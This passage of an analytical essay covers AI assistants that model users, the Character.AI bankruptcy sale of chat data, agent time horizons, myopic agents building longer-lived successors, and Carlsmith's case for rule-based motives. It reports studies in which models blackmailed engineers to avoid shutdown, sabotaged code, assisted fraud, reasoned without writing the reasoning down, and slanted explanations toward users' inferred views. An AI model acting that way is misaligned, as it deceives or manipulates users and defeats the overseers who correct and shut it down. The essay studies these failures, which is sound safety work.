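Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters and companions, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December, a new company called Smirks and Pangs won its platform at auction for just over $32 million. The deal needs court approval, and Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) lists hearings on 7 and 8 December.

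Character.AI's sale contract lists account details, users' characters and the content of their chats among the assets, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). The company has more than 21 million American accounts. Some of the chats are with characters posing as therapists and discuss suicide or eating disorders. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* adds that the sale also covers risk scores the company assigned to users it flagged. The buyer would therefore get some of what Character.AI inferred about users as well as what they typed.

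Character.AI says the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The data moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, which is a fair reason, since many users would presumably be upset to lose years of conversations with a favourite character. The company also says it won't transfer under-18s' accounts or data. But 42 state attorneys general objected that the agreement doesn't oblige the buyer to honour existing privacy promises or deletion requests. The contract does exclude data that Character.AI was already legally required to erase before the sale closes, which helps people who requested deletion in time.

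The buyer would also acquire the AI models and the training data. Subject to the law and any conditions the court imposes, it could then decide for itself what to reward and over how long a period, using chats written under the previous owner. A company's promise about how its assistant will use a profile may end when the company does, but data it never stored or actually deleted can't pass to anyone.

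## Whether the limits hold in more capable and longer-running agents

Researchers have tested most of the limits described so far in grid worlds, with simulated users or on fairly small language models. People now use much more capable systems, which have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, can work for hours without supervision, and help build the models that will replace them.

### What a model can tell from one conversation

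Kumar and Garrabrant hoped for systems that know too little about people to make a bad plan look good to an inspector. Language models, however, know a lot about people, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote, and having some idea of who is writing makes the next words easier to predict.

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models comments from real Reddit accounts and asked them to infer details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a remark about waiting at a hook turn on the way to work was enough to suggest that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

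In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to find an open-source chatbot's guesses about its user. The probes recovered the user's apparent age, gender, education and social class during the conversation. The researchers displayed these readings beside the chat, where users could change them and so change how the chatbot behaved.

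More recent work shows that models can act on guesses about their users without a separate profile. In Jain and colleagues' 2026 study, models slanted political explanations towards the views of students whose politics they could infer from the chats. Williams and colleagues' assistant recognised susceptible users within one or two exchanges.

Models are much worse at tracking changes in what a person wants. On HorizonBench, GPT-6 Astra usually missed such changes even with six months of conversations to work from. An assistant might therefore guess from a single message that Alice works nights, but fail to notice over six months that she has given up her diet.

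A ban on modeling humans would mostly fail in a chatbot, because even if a company keeps no file on Alice, the model will make a rough version of one each time she types. A more realistic rule would restrict what the assistant does with certain guesses about users, and somebody would have to check that it complied.

Probes partly address Garrabrant's worry that nobody can see what a system is doing with its knowledge of people. But a probe finds only the traits that researchers thought to look for, and it doesn't show whether the system means to use a trait to help or to manipulate. A model's written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to what it does with that knowledge. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An assistant with this ability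 could conclude that Alice is tired, and act on it, without recording the conclusion.

### Working for a day without asking

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that by November 2026 public models could complete software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. METR calls this figure a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures how much work a system can do in one go. The optimisation horizon is separate, since developers could train a system to do 27 hours' worth of work while rewarding it one step at a time.

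Long tasks still make the limits harder to keep, because the user's instructions don't cover every decision. Suppose Alice has a small catering firm and asks an agent to rebuild its booking system, a job that would take a programmer 27 hours. She hasn't said whether to keep old customers' details, or whether she would pay more for a system that is easier to maintain. The right database may depend on whether she will want a second kitchen next year. An agent that refuses to predict her wishes must still make these choices, and if it picks the standard options, it is guessing that she wants what most people want.

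If her instructions leave one choice open for every half-hour of work, the agent faces 54 of them. Suppose it makes each choice as she would have wanted 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all of them right is

0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 6%

With 99% accuracy, the figure is 58%. Many wrong choices would be trivial, and an agent can sometimes fix its own mistakes. But long unattended work needs good predictions of what the user wants, even for a request as ordinary as a booking system.

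Current models don't seem especially good at such predictions. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of that task is working out what the client would find useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its employees on tasks from its own work.

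People also dispute how long agents can work alone. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks with checkable answers are too tidy. He prefers AI companies' figures on their own staff's use of agents, which suggest that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. This is a stricter standard than METR's 50%, but Naam still finds a large gap when he applies the same standard to both. He raised the OpenAI figure because researchers had given the AI some ambiguous or impossible tasks, so some of the failures may come from the AI not knowing what the person wanted.

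OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 35% success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. In ordinary use, agents are therefore still unreliable when they work unsupervised for most of a day, but they are improving quickly enough that designers should plan for such work.

The obvious alternative to prediction is to have the agent stop and ask at set points. This would suit one person with one agent. But over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over 10% were running at least 16, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Suppose each question takes five minutes to answer, and each agent works at a person's pace and still makes 95% of its choices correctly.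 The costs would then look like this:

| Time between questions | Answering time per hour, 4 agents | Answering time per hour, 16 agents | Chance of a wrong choice since the last question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 40 minutes | 160 minutes | 5% |
| Three hours | 7 minutes | 27 minutes | 26% |
| Eight hours | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 56% |

A user with 16 agents wouldn't have time to answer questions from each one every half-hour. The user could answer them once a working day, but by then the agent has probably built several hours of work on a mistake. An agent that works faster than a person makes both problems worse. The user also has to spot the mistake when the agent stops, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain errors that take a lot of human effort to correct.

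An agent could ask only about choices that matter and are hard to undo, as a good contractor does. But it would then use its own model of Alice to decide what matters to her.

An agent in the off-switch game also defers less when interruptions carry a penalty. With gains and losses of 10, asking Alice yields 10(1 − p − e) more than acting without asking, where p is the agent's confidence that she would approve and e is her error rate. If she errs 5% of the time and questions carry no penalty, the agent asks until it is 95% sure. If each question lowers the payoff by 1, it stops asking at 85%. A developer who trains an agent to interrupt people less is therefore also training it to decide for them on weaker evidence, even if unintentionally.

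### Successors of a myopic agent

A limit on one system may not pass to the next, and AI now does a good deal of the work on new models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR concluded AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders can't examine this finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI stresses that people remain central to its research, although its agents succeed at monitoring training runs 79% of the time.

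Myopia is a particularly fragile limit because a myopic agent might build a successor that keeps acting long after the period the agent cares about. For example, an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist by tonight might be able to build either a successor that makes ten paperclips today and shuts down, or one that makes ten a day forever. Both would make ten by tonight, so the agent values them equally. It might even build the second because the program is slightly simpler without a rule for stopping.

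An agent with a short horizon could create a patient successor without any ambition or plan to escape its limits, since it has no reason to prefer or avoid one. Something similar could happen with much simpler tools. If Alice asks a one-step assistant to sort out her dinners, it might give another agent the standing job of keeping her eating well all winter, because she likes that idea tonight. The assistant's own horizon would still be one reply, but the agent it set up would have a goal that lasts for months.

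MIRI's early requirements for corrigibility included a condition that an agent build successors and helpers only if those also obey shutdown commands. Christiano's corrigible agent would meet this condition because it prefers successors that serve the overseer. But a purely myopic agent can't have this preference, because it would have to care about what its successors do after its own time horizon ends.

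With MONA, the restraint could come from the overseer instead. The overseer scores building a successor like any other step, and could give it a low score on seeing that the new agent had an open-ended goal. But an overseer reading thousands of lines of code might well not notice that a stopping rule is missing.

### Carlsmith's case for motives about actions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a more general reply in an essay he wrote when he was about to join Anthropic, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training gives AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a powerful enough system will pursue them with catastrophic results.

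Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world if an AI optimised them extremely hard. He thinks that even an AI with exactly the right goals would have a reason to take control. He would therefore avoid giving AI systems long-term goals of their own, and rely mainly on motives about actions for safety. An AI with such motives checks whether an action follows its instructions before taking it, and drops the action if it doesn't, even if obeying now means it will be unable to obey later, for example because someone will shut it down. A person with a strict rule against lying does the same when they refuse to tell one lie today that would save them from telling five next week.

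A rule about actions can cover building successors without extending the agent's horizon, because the agent only has to check whether its instructions allow it to build this particular successor.

Such motives may also tolerate more error than goals do. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI may still behave honestly in every dangerous situation it meets. He compares this to sorting photographs of cats, which a program can do well with a slightly strange concept of a cat. Producing the most catlike image possible would test that concept more harshly, because the search would favor images that fit whatever was strange about the concept.

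He concedes that people will want some systems to pursue results over years, such as making money for the next decade. He thinks these systems should do so only because someone instructed them to, so another copy of the same AI with different instructions would have no such aim. Many useful systems, including ones that monitor other AIs for suspicious behaviour, could stay fairly myopic. This approach is close to the design that consults a long-term model of Alice only when she asks, but it doesn't remove Thornley's trade-off between patience and shutdown. An agent with a ten-year instruction still gains by staying switched on, so its motive for accepting shutdown must outweigh that gain.

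Carlsmith discusses two ways these limits could fail. In one, an agent forbidden one route to its goal looks for the nearest route that its rules don't cover. Suppose Alice's assistant is trying to lower her blood pressure and has a rule against refusing her orders. If she orders a burger, it could delay the order. If developers forbid delays, it could mention her father's heart attack while she is choosing what to eat. Each new rule removes one tactic, but the assistant still has a reason to look for others.

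The other difficulty is how much weight to give a rule. If the assistant gives a weight of 8 to improving Alice's health and 5 to not pressuring her, it will pressure her. If developers raise the 5 to 500, even a 2% chance that a reminder counts as pressure carries an expected penalty of 10, which exceeds 8, so the assistant won't remind her of her own January rule. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea for similar reasons, whereas Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown absolute priority.

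Carlsmith's argument seems strongest for acts that are easy to recognise, such as disabling an off switch or copying oneself to another computer. It is weaker for slow influence. The assistant that soothes Alice for six months could pass every check, because no single reply is manipulative enough for the rule to reject. Carlsmith wouldn't rely on an AI's motives alone. He also wants developers to restrict what it can do, and he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power when their drives are strange.

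### Whether restraint carries over to new situations

Motives about actions are useful only if they still apply in situations that training didn't include. The best evidence on this concerns a different kind of misbehaviour. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this out of older Claude models.

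Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve the models' results on a separate, automated assessment of their behaviour. Similarly, training on invented temptations had already brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, yet the model misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training.

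Less direct training carried over better. Training a model to advise people on difficult ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, perhaps because it learned the reasoning as well as the right answers. Documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped, although they contained nothing like the test cases. ice-ice-bear (2026), a blogger who summarised the study, reports that this material reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, which is still far from safe.

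Seven months later Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' result, since they showed that some training can carry over a long way, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. Tests on agents give some support to his caution. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models working as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, that a developer testing only for blackmail would have missed.

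None of these experiments directly measured restraint in acting on guesses about a user. OpenAI's rule about the chocolate fondant, that the model should ask once and then do as the user says, might generalize from desserts to savings accounts but not to an agent twenty hours into a coding job. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by teaching one model the rule through shopping examples and another through the reasons for it, then giving both a long project in which the user's likely wishes differ from their actual instructions. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the second model would do better, but a model that knows the reasons for a rule can also use them to justify exceptions.

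Later training could also weaken restraint. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to further train small models that had received different amounts of alignment training, and the models that behaved better beforehand still behaved better afterwards, according to ice-ice-bear. This is encouraging, but the additional training was aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which describes AI agents devising training to correct ten alignment failures in models, acknowledges that nobody checked whether the improvements last through extensive training on other tasks. Training on long projects would be a demanding test, because it mostly rewards finishing, and stopping to ask the user a question delays finishing.

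### Competitors and other principals

A developer who finds a limit that holds can't make other developers keep it. A competitor could copy MONA and, with a small change to the training code, let later rewards count towards earlier steps again, and users probably wouldn't notice.

How strongly competitors are tempted to drop the limit depends on how much worse it makes their product. The diary companion's users were no happier when it had their full history, so a company that kept only short summaries would probably lose few of them. But Zhou and colleagues' coding agent solved over three times as many simulated tasks when it had a model of the developer's habits. Even if the benefit in real use is much smaller, a company that left such a model out of its coding agent would probably lose customers.

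Small disadvantages matter in AI because the leading companies are close together. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial, given that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments and independent testing, give outside evaluators access similar to employees', limit AI's role in improving itself, and control the pace of development. Such rules would also apply to competitors. They are aimed at much larger dangers than an over-familiar assistant, but evaluators with that access could at least find out what a company rewards its models for and over what period.

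Even without competitors, an assistant usually has to defer to more than one person. Suppose Alice shares her assistant with her partner, Sam, and they order through a delivery app whose owner also gives the assistant instructions. Alice has asked it to keep fast food out of the house, Sam wants a burger, and the app's owner wants it to suggest fries. If the assistant needs everyone's approval, it will do very little. If four principals each independently approve 80% of proposals, all four will approve only 41% of them.

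Anthropic and OpenAI handle conflicts between principals mainly by giving some principals more authority than others. This settles many conflicts, but the assistant then defers fully only to the highest-ranked principal and will sometimes overrule the rest. If it looks for a compromise instead, it has to predict what each person would accept. Adding principals therefore gives it a reason to model more people in more detail, including some who never agreed to be modeled.

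A simpler arrangement would let any principal stop the assistant but only some direct it. This fits Anthropic's view that stopping is rarely harmful, and the assistant would need to know almost nothing about what anyone wants. It would work well for a coding agent that several colleagues supervise. At home, though, Alice and Sam could each block the other's dinner every night.
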